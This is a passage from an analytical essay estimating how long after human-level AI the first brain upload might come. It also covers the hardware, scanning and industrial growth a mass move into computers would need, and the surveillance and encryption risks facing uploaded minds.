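Another drawback of X-rays is that they can distinguish very few kinds of protein. They would be enough only if a synapse's proteins could be predicted from its shape. To find out, researchers could scan samples from every brain region with expansion microscopy and look for a pattern linking shape to proteins, which AI would probably be good at. AI might also fill in parts of a brain that nobody had scanned. This is risky when emulating a particular person, because a guessed synapse might hold part of a memory, and the program would then invent the memory, much as the language model trained on a diary did.

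More exotic machines are hard to rule out. One participant in the 2023 discussion imagined a chip covered in tiny sensors that reads tissue molecule by molecule as it takes it apart, but conceded that nobody can build one now. The memo's case against such ideas rests mostly on general scepticism, and djbinder admits to not having looked very hard. Still, a faster scanner for dead brains would save at most a few years and a lot of money, whereas one that could record individual synapses changing in a living brain would save far more, because it would also reveal the update rules.

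### Learning how a brain changes

The update rules are the largest unknown in the schedule. Physiologists can predict fairly well how a neuron responds over a few milliseconds. But over minutes and hours, synapses become stronger or weaker, and over days and weeks, neurons form new synapses and lose old ones. These slower processes involve more chemistry and are less well understood. The human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types of neuron, and according to djbinder, nobody has tried to learn the full rules for one of them.

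Part of the difficulty is that the microscopes that show a synapse in full detail require dead tissue, so researchers cannot use them to examine the same synapse twice and see how it changed over a day.

Small errors in the rules could matter a lot. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories. Yet people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. djbinder infers from this that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably be coherent, but might learn and feel like someone on a long course of drugs. The retired nurse would recognise her brother on the first day, but might be a noticeably different person a year later.

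The memo considers three sources of evidence about the rules.

Scanners that record whole living brains average the activity of thousands or millions of neurons, so many different sets of rules would fit the same recording. Better recordings may not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that several models often fit what researchers see by passively watching neurons, so researchers need to stimulate particular cells and see what happens.

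**Neurons grown in dishes.** Technicians turn stem cells into neurons, let them mature, stimulate them, stop all chemical activity at a chosen moment and examine the result. Each neuron shows the outcome at only one moment, so the experiments require huge numbers of cells. Experimenters needed only about a hundred recordings to describe one classic rule for one type of synapse, and thousands to model a single chemical pathway. A million measurements, which would cost about $100 million, might be enough for the whole brain if each type of neuron can be studied separately. If the rules depend heavily on context, the number could be 100 million, which would cost $5–10 billion, or more.

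More money can buy more dishes, but every batch takes one to three months to mature. Neurons may also behave differently in the artificial conditions of a dish than in a brain, so even a superintelligence that derived perfect rules from the dishes might have the wrong rules for the nurse's brain.

A recent simulation tracked about 1,000 molecules for ten seconds inside a dendritic spine, one of the tiny bumps on a neuron where many of its synapses sit. It took roughly ten days on one computing node. Simulating minutes or hours with more of the relevant chemistry would cost $20,000 to $2 million per measurement, compared with $30–100 for a measurement in a dish. But a simulation shows every moment instead of only the last, and superintelligent AI might find much cheaper ways to run it.

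More intelligence would probably save the most time in simulation, because AI can invent a better algorithm in a day but cannot make a neuron mature faster. Simulation also has the best chance of replacing most of the laboratory work. However, it needs a correct list of the molecules involved and their reaction rates, and somebody would have to test its predictions on real cells.

Most of this work would only need to be done once, because people seem to differ mainly in how their brains are wired, and much less in the rules by which that wiring changes. The time between the first and second uploads could therefore be much shorter than the time between human-level AI and the first upload.

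### Seven months or several years

The memo assumes that the main steps happen mostly one after another, because a mouse emulation needs the neuron rules and nobody should scan a human brain before the mouse emulation works.

| Step | Shortest | Longest | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the neuron rules | 3 months | 12 months | Two to four batches of neurons, each needing 1 to 3 months to mature |
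| Testing on mice | 2 months | 4 months | Scanning a brain, running the emulation, comparing behaviour, fixing mistakes |
| Scanning a human | 2 months | 4 months | Preparing and imaging tissue |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months | |

The shortest times add up to seven months, which djbinder rounds to six "at the very optimistic end", while calling more than twelve months more realistic. The memo's opening summary, however, gives several years. Several years is the better forecast, because the schedule leaves out much of what usually delays a project.

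Scanning a human brain in three months would require building 64,000 microscopes first. If the factory starts before the mouse tests finish, its microscopes may be unable to see a protein that the tests show to be essential, but starting later would delay the scan. Careful researchers might also want to emulate monkeys first, since a mistake with the human brain would destroy the only copy of the person.

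Under the schedule, the researchers also have superintelligent help from the first day. If superintelligence arrived five years after human-level AI, the project would have weaker help during those years. Large numbers of human-level AIs could still make progress by tracing neurons, building microscopes and studying worms and fish, but an upload would be unlikely within 20 months of AI matching professionals.

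Schons is sceptical for a more general reason. He expects extraordinary acceleration in some places, but doubts that the gains will multiply across a project with dozens of interdependent steps. To see how much this could matter, suppose human-level AI arrived in 2035, with 60 years of unaided work remaining, and did all the thinking instantly, leaving only the unavoidable waiting. An upload would then take 20 years if waiting made up a third of the 60 years, or 10 years if it made up a sixth. The memo's schedule implies that waiting makes up between 1 and 3 percent.

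Such a small share is possible. So few people work on brain emulation that much of the delay in an unaided forecast is time spent waiting for money, staff and better tools. A thousand laboratories could often do at the same time the experiments that one laboratory would do in sequence over ten years. But the share has to stay that small through every failed experiment, and work on the worm has involved a long series of failures.

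### Amodei's longer estimate

Amodei is optimistic about AI and biology, but he still puts uploading outside his window of five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which is well beyond matching professionals. The only reason he gives in the passage is "significant technological and societal challenges".

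He gives his general reasons earlier in the essay. Biological processes in cells and animals run at a fixed speed, useful data may not exist yet, and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has finished. Laws and people's reluctance to change also cause delays. Even during the COVID pandemic, approving the first mRNA vaccines took nine months, though he thinks about two would have been enough.

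He also thinks intelligence can remove a lot of delay. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The delay came from the lack of an idea rather than from slow experiments, and a million tireless researchers might have had that idea much sooner. He therefore expects the most important discoveries in biology to come at least ten times as fast.

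His century of progress in five to ten years means neuroscience would move 10 to 20 times as fast as now. At that speed, the 60 years of work left in 2035 would take three to six years, well within his window. Yet he puts uploading outside it, so he must think that uploading would take unaided researchers more than a century, that it would speed up less than the rest of neuroscience, or that society would hold it back. He does not say which, so his essay is more useful as a warning from a well-informed optimist than as an independent estimate.

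His reasoning about delays challenges the memo more specifically. He is open to AI producing 1,000 years of progress within five to ten years, but "very skeptical" that it could produce 100 years' worth in one, because the first results take time to arrive. A large enough effort can run many experiments side by side, but each line of research still has to go through some number of rounds, and getting a century of results in a year would require too many things to work the first time. Compressing 60 years into seven months means making just over 100 years of progress per year, almost exactly the pace he doubts.

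A critic could reply that nobody knows how many rounds are unavoidable. AI could choose better experiments and learn more from each, and researchers could replace some mouse tests with organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. An organoid can be thin enough for researchers to film every cell while it is alive. They could then scan it and check whether an emulation reproduces the recorded activity, without waiting for an animal to grow or learn. Dalrymple thought laboratories could run many of these tests quickly. However, an organoid has no childhood memories or recognisable behaviour, so these tests can't show whether an emulation reproduces a person.

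### How long it takes to check a person

Some faults might take years to appear. An upload might pass every test in its first week, then lose interest in its family over the next three years. Even a superintelligence would have to wait three years to observe this, unless it ran the upload faster than real time. Amodei raises a similar problem about ageing in a footnote, where he says that medicine might double the human lifespan within the period his forecast covers without anyone being able to know it yet.

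The memo estimates that current connections between chips would limit an emulation to about five times the speed of a brain, so checking three years of experience would take at least seven months. If five successive versions each developed a fault after three years of experience, finding those faults would take three years of real time. Faster hardware would shorten this, and crude faults such as confusion or madness would show up much earlier.

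Researchers also can't compare the upload with an exact control, because scanning destroys the brain and nobody can see how the original would have changed. With mice, they can at least train a large group, scan half of them and compare the emulations with the living half over many months. For a human, they could ask the upload about memories the person had recorded in a sealed diary, and friends could judge whether it still seemed like the same person. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard tests even for emulations of small animals.

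This is a good argument that trustworthy uploading will take years, but a weaker argument that the first upload will take that long. A dying person may prefer a poor chance of waking up as themselves to no chance at all, and only one country would need to allow the procedure. The first faithful upload could therefore exist some years before anyone can show that it is faithful. The wait for proof matters more for how many people follow and whether anybody would trust an upload to run a company or a government department.

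Testing can also delay the first upload if early attempts fail. If a fault appears three years into an upload's life, its builders have to decide whether to repair a person, start again with another brain, or stop. Public opposition after one badly damaged upload could halt the work for much longer than the repair would take.

### A range for the lag

The time from human-level AI to the first upload consists of the wait for superintelligence and the work that remains afterwards. For the wait, the table below uses the earlier estimates, with deliberate limits included.

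The table assumes a 45 percent chance of an upload within 5 years of superintelligence, about 60 percent within 7 or 8 years, and 80 percent within 17 or 18. These figures are judgements, and they are slower than the memo's schedule because they allow for delays from failed experiments, missing proteins, factories and lawmakers. If superintelligence doesn't arrive within the 20 years, human-level AI might still roughly double the pace of research. Between 2035 and 2055, that would produce as much research as 40 years of unaided work, which the baseline gives a 20 percent chance of leading to an upload. The table uses a slightly higher figure because AI might more than double the pace.

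| Superintelligence arrives after human-level AI | Chance | Upload within 10 years | Upload within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 44% | 60% | 80% |
| In 5 to 10 years | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| In 10 to 20 years | 14% | 5% | 45% |
| Not within 20 years | 22% | 5% | 25% |
| **All cases** | **100%** | **34%** | **61%** |

The chance of an upload within 10 years of human-level AI is therefore about one in three, and within 20 years about three in five. The median lag is roughly 15 years, and the interquartile range is about 8 to 35 years. Link 2 of the claim is probably false if the limit is 10 years, but more likely true than false if it is 20. Measured from superintelligence instead, the median lag is about six years, close to the memo's "several years".

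The short end of the estimate depends mostly on the update rules. There is perhaps a 12 percent chance of a lag of five years or less, which would require superintelligence to come almost at once and then learn the rules from simulations and a few batches of neurons. If the rules were simple enough for that, the main remaining task would be scanning, which money can speed up.

The longest estimates depend on two assumptions. The first is that researchers draw wrong conclusions about neurons in a brain from neurons in a dish, so each correction has to wait for another round of animal experiments, and eventually for another human subject. The second is that a lasting limit on AI leaves the work to human-level systems. A convincing mouse emulation that keeps learning for months, as its living littermates do, would be strong evidence against the first assumption and would justify moving much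 of the probability now placed beyond 20 years into the first decade.

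## Estimating when most activity would move into computers

Most consequential activity could move into computers (link 3 of the claim) through mass uploading or through AI alone. The first upload would be one person running on a very large computer. An upload needs about a thousand times as much hardware as an AI worker, so AI would probably take over the work long before most people had uploaded.

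### Hardware for a billion uploads

djbinder's memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, measures hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its central estimate is that one person running at normal speed would need 20,000 units. It also projects that the world will have 100 million units by the end of 2027. All the world's AI chips together could then run about 5,000 people.

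The memo does not extend this to a whole society, but a rough calculation is easy. A billion people would need

20,000 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^13 units,

which is 200,000 times the projected stock, or about 17.6 doublings. If each unit drew 1 kilowatt, including cooling, the total would be 20,000 terawatts, about a thousand times the world's present energy use. Spread evenly over the Earth's surface, that much waste heat would warm the planet about ten times as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. On today's chips, a billion uploads would have to live in space.

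Better chips and algorithms would change these figures a great deal. For N people who need c units each, and a stock S that doubles every T years, the wait is

years = T × log₂(N × c / S).

The table applies this to a billion people, starting from a stock of 100 million units.

| Units per person | Doublings | Power at 1 kW per unit | Years if stock doubles every 7 months | Years if stock doubles every 2 years |
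|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 (memo's high estimate) | 18.6 | 40,000 TW | 11 | 37 |
| 20,000 (memo's central estimate) | 17.6 | 20,000 TW | 10 | 35 |
| 5,000 (if memory were no obstacle) | 15.6 | 5,000 TW | 9 | 31 |
| 20 (a thousandfold saving) | 7.6 | 20 TW | 4.5 | 15 |

The third row is fairly realistic. An emulation needs most of its chips to store the state of every synapse. The calculations alone would occupy only about 5,000 units, so chips with more memory could reduce the number of units needed by a factor of four.

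The last row requires a different kind of improvement. The memo cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second would be enough for a brain's cognitive work, hundreds of times fewer than the emulation performs. One way to approach that efficiency would be to train a smaller network to imitate the emulation. djbinder thinks this might work for the next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident about months or years. A network that learned only the retired nurse's outward behaviour would also be a simulation of her rather than an upload.

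AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, partly because companies have diverted money, factories and electricity from other uses. They cannot keep doing this once AI uses most of those resources. After that, computing capacity can grow only as fast as industry grows and chips improve.

The doublings don't have to wait for the first upload, though. If human-level AI arrived in 2035 and the first upload followed in 2050, hardware for a billion people would be ready in about 2063 at the slower rate and before 2040 at the faster one. At the faster rate, the hardware would exist before the first upload, and the obstacle would be persuading its owners to give it up. At $2 per chip-hour, one upload would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The price of chips would have to fall ten-thousandfold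 to bring the cost of an upload down to $35,000 a year.

### Scanning a billion people

Moving a billion existing people into computers would require a billion scans, whereas a billion copies of one volunteer would require only one. About 62 million people die each year. If all of them chose to upload, and each scan took 16,000 microscope-years, the memo's figure for fast microscopes that nobody has yet built, about a trillion microscopes would have to run continuously. That is more than 100 for every person alive, and at that rate moving a billion people would still take 16 years. An automated economy might eventually build that many microscopes, or better ones, but probably not within a few years of the first upload.

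Many people would also refuse. The scan destroys the brain, so anyone who thinks the resulting program is somebody else will regard the procedure as death. People who hold that view often argue for it by imagining a scanner that leaves the brain intact. The nurse would wake up in her own bed while the upload ran elsewhere, and she would not think she had moved. Destroying her brain doesn't seem to turn the upload into her. People who disagree answer that surviving means having your memories and character continue, and that in the imagined case she survives as both the woman in the bed and the upload.

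In a 2020 survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers whether a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation. About 54 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would die, and about 28 percent towards survival. This is weak evidence about what the public would do.

Opinions about uploading might change once friends and relatives seemed happy as uploads. But an upload would remember being the original and sincerely report having survived whether or not it had, so its testimony could not settle whether people survive uploading. Chalmers thinks it would be better to replace the brain gradually while the person remains conscious. That would require machines that can work inside a living brain, which are much further off than microscopes that scan a dead one.

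### How fast physical industry could grow

Uploads and AI both need chips, power stations and buildings, so the speed of link 3 depends partly on how fast industry can expand. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that it could expand quickly. They expect AI first to direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots, doubling their number about once a year. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

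Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for the robot stage from American government statistics on what 402 industries buy from one another. The calculation finds the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. In an economy with only one product, that rate would be

g = (1 − a)/k − d,

where a is the share of output that production uses up as materials, k is the equipment needed per unit of yearly output, and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year. With invented values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, g is 0.73 a year and the economy doubles in about 11 months.

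Real economies grow far more slowly because new factories need workers, who can't be manufactured. These economies therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If AI could operate robots, that limit would disappear. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labor around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder finds that an automated economy using the production methods of 2017 would double in about a year, or in well under two years even with construction delays. If half its output went to consumption, it would double every 20 months.

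*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer analysis on LessWrong, makes the same kind of calculation and finds comparable rates for other rich countries. These are maximum rates for an economy that already has its robots and automated factories. Growth would be slower at first, and Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. If the whole world followed this path from about 3.5 terawatts, and generation then doubled every one to two years, it would reach the 20,000 terawatts needed for a billion uploads 17 to 27 years after the build-out began. Better chips would shorten this time more easily than faster construction would.

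Robots are scarce too. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts 2025 production of humanoid robots at about 16,000, with output doubling every six months. At that pace, output would reach about 500,000 a year in 2028, which is the most that suppliers of precision gears could support. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise with demand, but it would have to rise very quickly to allow Binder's forecast of tens of millions of robots within a few years of human-level AI.

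A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would want all these goods, since nobody buys a car every other day. One reply compared the economy to a video game in which automated factories build more factories and the local animals hardly matter. That describes a world in which people have lost control. If people keep control, they have to choose growth over consumption year after year for this to happen. Binder thinks competition would push countries to choose growth, because a two-year lead in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. Military competition makes this plausible for some countries, but that doesn't mean anyone would spend the extra output on uploads. It could go to living standards instead, since bringing everyone up to the level of a wealthy American would by itself take more than ten times today's physical output.

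### How slowly people might adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), treats inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them as separate stages. Each stage has its own speed limits, so AI can take decades to transform an economy even when invention is rapid. They compare AI to electricity, which was transformative but spread through ordinary institutions.

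Narayanan has also used the electrification of factories to explain the delay. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. A hospital that gives its staff an AI assistant without reorganizing their work may likewise gain little.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) later defended the framework with an explicit exception, saying it holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, breaks the pattern. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but argues that no achievement inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) again argued that the pace will depend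 more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. In their example, AI might design a drug quickly, but clinical trials take years, and shortening them would require regulators to change how they work.

Binder replies that AI workers will spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways. A company doesn't have to redesign its offices to hire another good accountant. This is persuasive where a new company staffed by AI can take customers from an old one, as in software or design, but much less so for surgery, policing or the courts, where laws determine who may do the work and customers can't easily go elsewhere. Uploading would be among the slowest technologies to spread, because regulators would have to approve a procedure that destroys the patient's brain.

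A late date for human-level AI makes a short lag to widespread use more likely. If human-level AI arrives in 2047, organisations will already have had more than twenty years to rearrange themselves around AI that could do most of their work, and the remaining delay might be short, whereas most of that rearrangement will still lie ahead if it arrives in 2029. Part of the disagreement between *AI 2027* and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) therefore depends on when human-level AI arrives, although Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

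### What a mostly digital society would look like

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* contains the most detailed account of a society of emulated people. *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, summarises its reasoning. A company with a thousand vacancies could find one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times. Because anyone could copy workers, wages would fall to the cost of renting the hardware that runs them. Most of the population would be copies of a few highly productive people. A company could give one copy a holiday, duplicate it every morning so that each worker remembered being well rested, and delete the duplicates at night.

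This economy depends on uploads arriving before human-level AI. If AI does the same work for a small fraction of the cost, an emulated programmer cannot earn enough to rent her hardware, and she can exist only on savings or somebody else's support. Companies would copy AI systems by the million instead of uploads, and uploads might live more like pensioners.

Holden Karnofsky's essays focus more on what digital people could do with their freedom. They could choose their surroundings, use copies of themselves to try out different ways of living, and settle anywhere with computers and energy. They could also act in the physical world by taking remote jobs or controlling robot bodies. His account depends less on wages than Hanson's, so cheap AI labour weakens it less, but digital people would still need somebody to provide the hardware.

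Hanson imagines a digital society divided by speed, where some people run thousands of times faster than a brain and others run far slower. To someone running at 10,000 times normal speed, a minute of ordinary conversation would feel like a week. The chips in the memo could not run an emulation that fast. For every tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, they must all finish their calculations and exchange results. At five times normal speed they have 20 microseconds to do both, and the calculations for the neurons take about 11. At ten times normal speed they would have 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculations alone. Much faster minds would require different hardware or much simpler emulations.

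Running minds more slowly could make them cheaper. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that running at half speed halves the computing cost but leaves the memory cost unchanged, so slowing down saves money only until memory becomes the main expense. Hanson estimated from the prices of the time that the slowest emulations would run at about a ten-billionth of human speed. In the memo's design, memory is the main expense even at normal speed, so slowing down wouldn't save much unless the emulation first moved from the fast memory on AI chips to cheap disks.

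Physical distance would matter more to fast minds than to us. A signal in an optical fibre takes about 100 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres and back. Two people on a video call barely notice that delay, but to minds running at 1,000 times normal speed it would feel like 100 seconds. For the delay to feel shorter than a fifth of a second, they would have to be within about 20 kilometres of each other. Fast minds would therefore cluster in places with plenty of power and cooling.

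Those places could burn, flood or lose power. The review describes an uploaded person who retires by running so slowly that a small investment covers the rent. At a thousandth of normal speed, twenty years of politics would feel like about a week, and a war might destroy the data centre before the retiree could react.

### The route through AI alone

The second route needs far less hardware. Suppose an AI worker occupies 16 chips, the upper end of the memo's figure for current models, and works around the clock, matching the hours of about four people. Matching the working hours of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would then take 14 billion H100-equivalents, 140 times the stock projected for the end of 2027. That stock would have to double 7.1 times, which would take about 4 years at the recent pace or 14 years if it doubled every two years. At 100 chips per AI worker, those times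 would be about 6 and 20 years.

These years are counted from the end of 2027, so if human-level AI arrived in the late 2030s, much or all of the hardware might already exist. Physical work would also need robots, but link 3 is mainly about planning, research and decision-making, most of which AI could do without robots.

Most work could move into computers while people still make the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a future in which people spend more and more of their jobs controlling AI. A planning officer, for example, might leave most of the analysis to an AI but still read it, question it and sometimes reject it. If the officer instead approved hundreds of recommendations a day without reading them, the AI would in practice be making the decisions.

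Competition would push many organisations towards the second arrangement, since waiting for a person to read everything is slow. Governments might follow. Binder argues that rulers have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Automated industry and weapons would remove that need, much as oil revenue lets some governments ignore their people now. That could leave either a few people or nobody in control of the machines. If a few people kept control, the most important decisions would still be made by humans.

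The estimates below are judgements, measured from the arrival of human-level AI. They allow for the slow view, deliberate limits on AI and the time before a first upload.

| Outcome | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most cognitive work | 70% | 88% |
| AI makes most important decisions in practice | 35% | 55% |
| A billion uploads are running, including copies | 1% | 8% |
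| Most people then alive have uploaded | under 1% | 2% |

Link 3 is therefore slightly more likely than not within 20 years if it means that AI makes the important decisions, and very unlikely if it means that people move into computers. Cheap emulation could raise the estimate in the third row considerably. The estimate in the fourth row would change much less, because it also depends on scanning billions of brains and on people agreeing to the procedure. Laws requiring people to make certain decisions would lower the estimate in the second row if those people had enough time and knowledge to disagree with the AI.

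### The people who keep their bodies

Digital minds could soon outnumber human ones, and Binder expects AI minds to do so by a wide margin within a few doublings of an automated economy. But physical interaction would still matter to the people who remain. Even if there were a trillion digital minds, eight billion people with bodies would still eat, fall ill, raise children and fear violence. A woman hiding from a violent former husband would have the same reason to care who knew her address as she does now.

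In Hanson's future, the remaining humans are mostly rich because they own the assets of a fast-growing economy. They might have little influence on what the faster minds do and still live comfortably among other people. Surveillance of these people would be irrelevant only if nothing mattered except influence on the long-run future, an assumption that many people who accept the forecasts of uploading and superintelligence would reject.

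The physical world would also still matter to the course of the future. Most of the work in Binder's fastest-growing economy is construction, machining and assembly, and its main products are machinery, materials, energy and factories. Even if AI made every decision in that economy, anyone who could seize a chip factory or cut off a data centre's electricity would still have power over the minds that depended on them.

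## Checking what surveillance would still do in a society of digital minds

If people spent nearly all their time in computers, cameras in streets and homes would have little to film. *Future Imperfect* (Friedman, 2008) makes this argument about people who keep their bodies but live mostly online. Digital minds would be more exposed than those people, because somebody would have to run the machine that carried their conversations, and that machine would also hold their memories.

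### Friedman's two worlds

Friedman expects small, cheap cameras to make physical life public, especially once software can recognise faces and search the recordings, while encryption makes online life private. Public-key encryption relies on calculations that are much easier to do than to reverse. In an example from Friedman's 2002 draft of *Future Imperfect*, most people can multiply 293 by 751 fairly quickly with pencil and paper, but need much longer to find those two numbers from their product, 220,043. Encryption uses far larger numbers. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps another key secret to unscramble it. The secret key can also sign messages, so people can build a reputation under an invented name without revealing who they are.

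How much privacy people have overall then depends on where they spend their lives. Suppose someone spends a share p of life in the physical world, where others can observe a share s of what happens, and the rest online, where others can observe a share d. Then

observed share of life = p × s + (1 − p) × d.

Friedman gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. If cameras capture 99 percent of physical life and encryption leaves 1 percent of online life exposed, others can observe 89 percent of the life of someone who spends 90 percent of it in the physical world. For someone who spends 10 percent of it there, the figure is 11 percent.

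Virtual reality would move people from the physical world to the online one. Goggles and headphones simulate only sight and sound, but Friedman imagines a "deep" version that sends signals straight to the nervous system and works for every sense, as dreams do. Visits to friends, trials and peace conferences could all take place in it, because they consist of people exchanging information. Farming would remain physical, because people would still need real food. In the chapter *Interesting Times*, Friedman concludes that deep virtual reality would put everything important online, "leaving the automated cameras of the transparent society very little to watch".

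He sees a weak point where the physical and digital worlds meet. Encrypting a letter doesn't keep it secret if a camera films its author typing it. People would need either homes that remain private or a link between brain and computer that outsiders can't observe.

The argument also holds only if d stays small. If whoever runs the computers can observe 99 percent of online life, moving online changes nothing. In *A World of Strong Privacy* (1996), Friedman predicted that encryption, networks and virtual reality would bring unprecedented privacy, and encrypted messaging did become common. But much of online life now passes through companies that have to read the data to provide their services. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has to reveal the question to the company that runs it.

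Friedman sees one advantage in combining a public physical world with a private online one. Strong online privacy would help criminals, since an agency for hired killers could build a trusted brand while its owners stayed anonymous. But the murders would still take place in the physical world, where cameras would record them, so each killer would go to prison after one job. Digital minds would lose that protection, because someone could delete an upload, or copy her and torment the copy, without doing anything that a camera outside the computer would record.

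### Brin's alternative

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the science fiction writer David Brin compares two imaginary cities with cameras on every lamp post. Only the police see the pictures in the first city, while in the second anyone can look through any street camera and into the police control room, though homes stay private. Street crime has almost vanished from both. But in the second city, an officer who arrests a teenage shoplifter is careful to respect the suspect's rights, because thousands of strangers may be watching.

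Brin thinks criticism is the only reliable cure for error and that powerful people avoid it when they can, so the public has to be able to watch them. He thinks banning cameras would fail because governments, companies and rich criminals would keep using smaller ones in secret while everyone else believed they had privacy.

Friedman finds this appealing but doubts that governments would allow it. The agency that installs the cameras controls the footage, and it can leave parts of the police station out of view. People who are always visible would become guarded, and their conversation would turn bland or cryptic. Convincing forgeries would make recordings weaker evidence.

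AI makes equal access harder to achieve. The online essay *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* argues that cheap AI will let people record far more, process more of what they record and interpret it better. An ordinary camera can already pick up a person's heartbeat from tiny changes in the colour of their face. A government with a much more capable AI than a citizen has will learn more from the same footage.

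Brin's idea may still suit digital minds better than Friedman's. Brin's open city keeps cameras out of homes and puts them in the control room. The equivalent for uploads would be to keep their minds private but publish a record of everyone who copied, paused or altered them. That would help only if operators couldn't falsify the record, which is one reason to keep watching the operators in person.

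### What an operator can do to a mind

According to Friedman, there are only two ways to control information about yourself. You can let other people have it and make rules about how they use it, which he thinks doesn't work, or you can avoid giving it to them. An upload on somebody else's computer can't do the second, because the operator already has all its information.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Anders Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulated person, or copy them without their noticing. An operator could not learn what the retired nurse thinks of her brother from a list of her synapses, but could run a copy of her and ask. If the copy refused to answer, the operator could go back to the saved version and try again, without the original nurse ever finding out.

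In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a society of emulated workers. A few of them let anyone copy and run them, but most fear theft, because a thief could torture or enslave the copy, expose its secrets or make its owner's investments worthless. Hanson also expects emulations to be able to read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. Two business partners might agree to do this to check that neither was lying, and an employer might make it a condition of the job.

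Theft could matter to governments as well. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the risk depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise international politics if that time is easy to steal. A country that broke into a rival's data centres could run its own workers there at the rival's expense. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour developing emulation openly, with public methods and software, but they think openness could make matters worse if computers prove impossible to secure.

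Chomanski looks to institutions to protect emulations. He compares making an emulation to raising a child with an implant that lets one man change the child's personality or kill the child by pressing a button. The implant would do no harm in a society of perfectly just people, and nobody should create such a child in a society of sadists. In the real world, whether creating the child is acceptable depends on what restrains the man with the button. Chomanski prefers several competing institutions to a single central one, partly because each supplier has less power over a person who can get what they need from many others.

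Competition among hosts would help the nurse if her host threatened to switch her off, because she could move to another. It would do less to prevent copying, because each host she left might keep a copy of her and she could not check. Moving often would make her safer from threats but give more hosts the chance to steal a copy.

### What encryption could protect, and at what cost

Ordinary encryption protects data that a computer is storing or sending, but the computer has to unscramble the data before working on it. With fully homomorphic encryption, the computer can add and multiply the scrambled numbers directly and return a scrambled answer that only the holder of the key can read. In principle, a digital mind could run this way without the machine's owner learning anything about the mind's thoughts.

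Running a language model on encrypted data is still extremely slow. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an open-source program for this called Themis and ran a small model on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. One pass through the model took 366 seconds on an H100 chip. Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported in *TurboFHE* that a similar task took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

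Without encryption, the task requires about 2 trillion operations, since the model has 8 billion parameters and uses two operations per parameter for each token. An H100 can do several hundred trillion operations a second, so it would finish in roughly a hundredth of a second. Encryption therefore makes the work about 10,000 times slower.

If an emulated brain carried the same penalty, one upload would need 200 million H100-equivalents instead of the 20,000 in djbinder's central estimate. That is twice the world stock the memo projects for the end of 2027.

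Adding chips might not be enough either. A computer can multiply scrambled numbers only a limited number of times before it has to refresh them. In a test by You and colleagues, one refresh took 11.5 milliseconds on eight H100s. The emulation in djbinder's memo updates the brain every tenth of a millisecond. If each update required one refresh, the upload would run 115 times slower than a biological brain.

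These figures are likely to improve. Fan and colleagues' program was already 4.5 times as fast as an older method they adapted for comparison, and engineers are designing chips for this kind of encryption. But even if the encryption required no extra computation, an upload would still have several problems.

Fan and colleagues' system hides the user's prompt but not the model's weights. In an upload, the equivalent of the weights is the person, so the system would have to scramble those too, which takes more computation. Their design also assumes that the server's operator may try to read the data but will follow instructions. An operator who didn't follow them could still damage the mind or switch it off.

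Someone must also hold the decryption key. A chatbot user can keep it on a phone, but an upload can't keep it herself, because her whole mind is inside the computer she doesn't trust. A relative, a lawyer or a separate device would have to hold it and decrypt what she said, and whoever controlled the key would gain much of the power the operator had lost.

Chip makers already sell a compromise, processors with sealed sections meant to keep out even the machine's owner. These slow the work only a little, but customers have to trust the manufacturer, and security researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken several designs. So a camera at the server room door would help protect minds running on such chips.

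### What would still happen in the physical world

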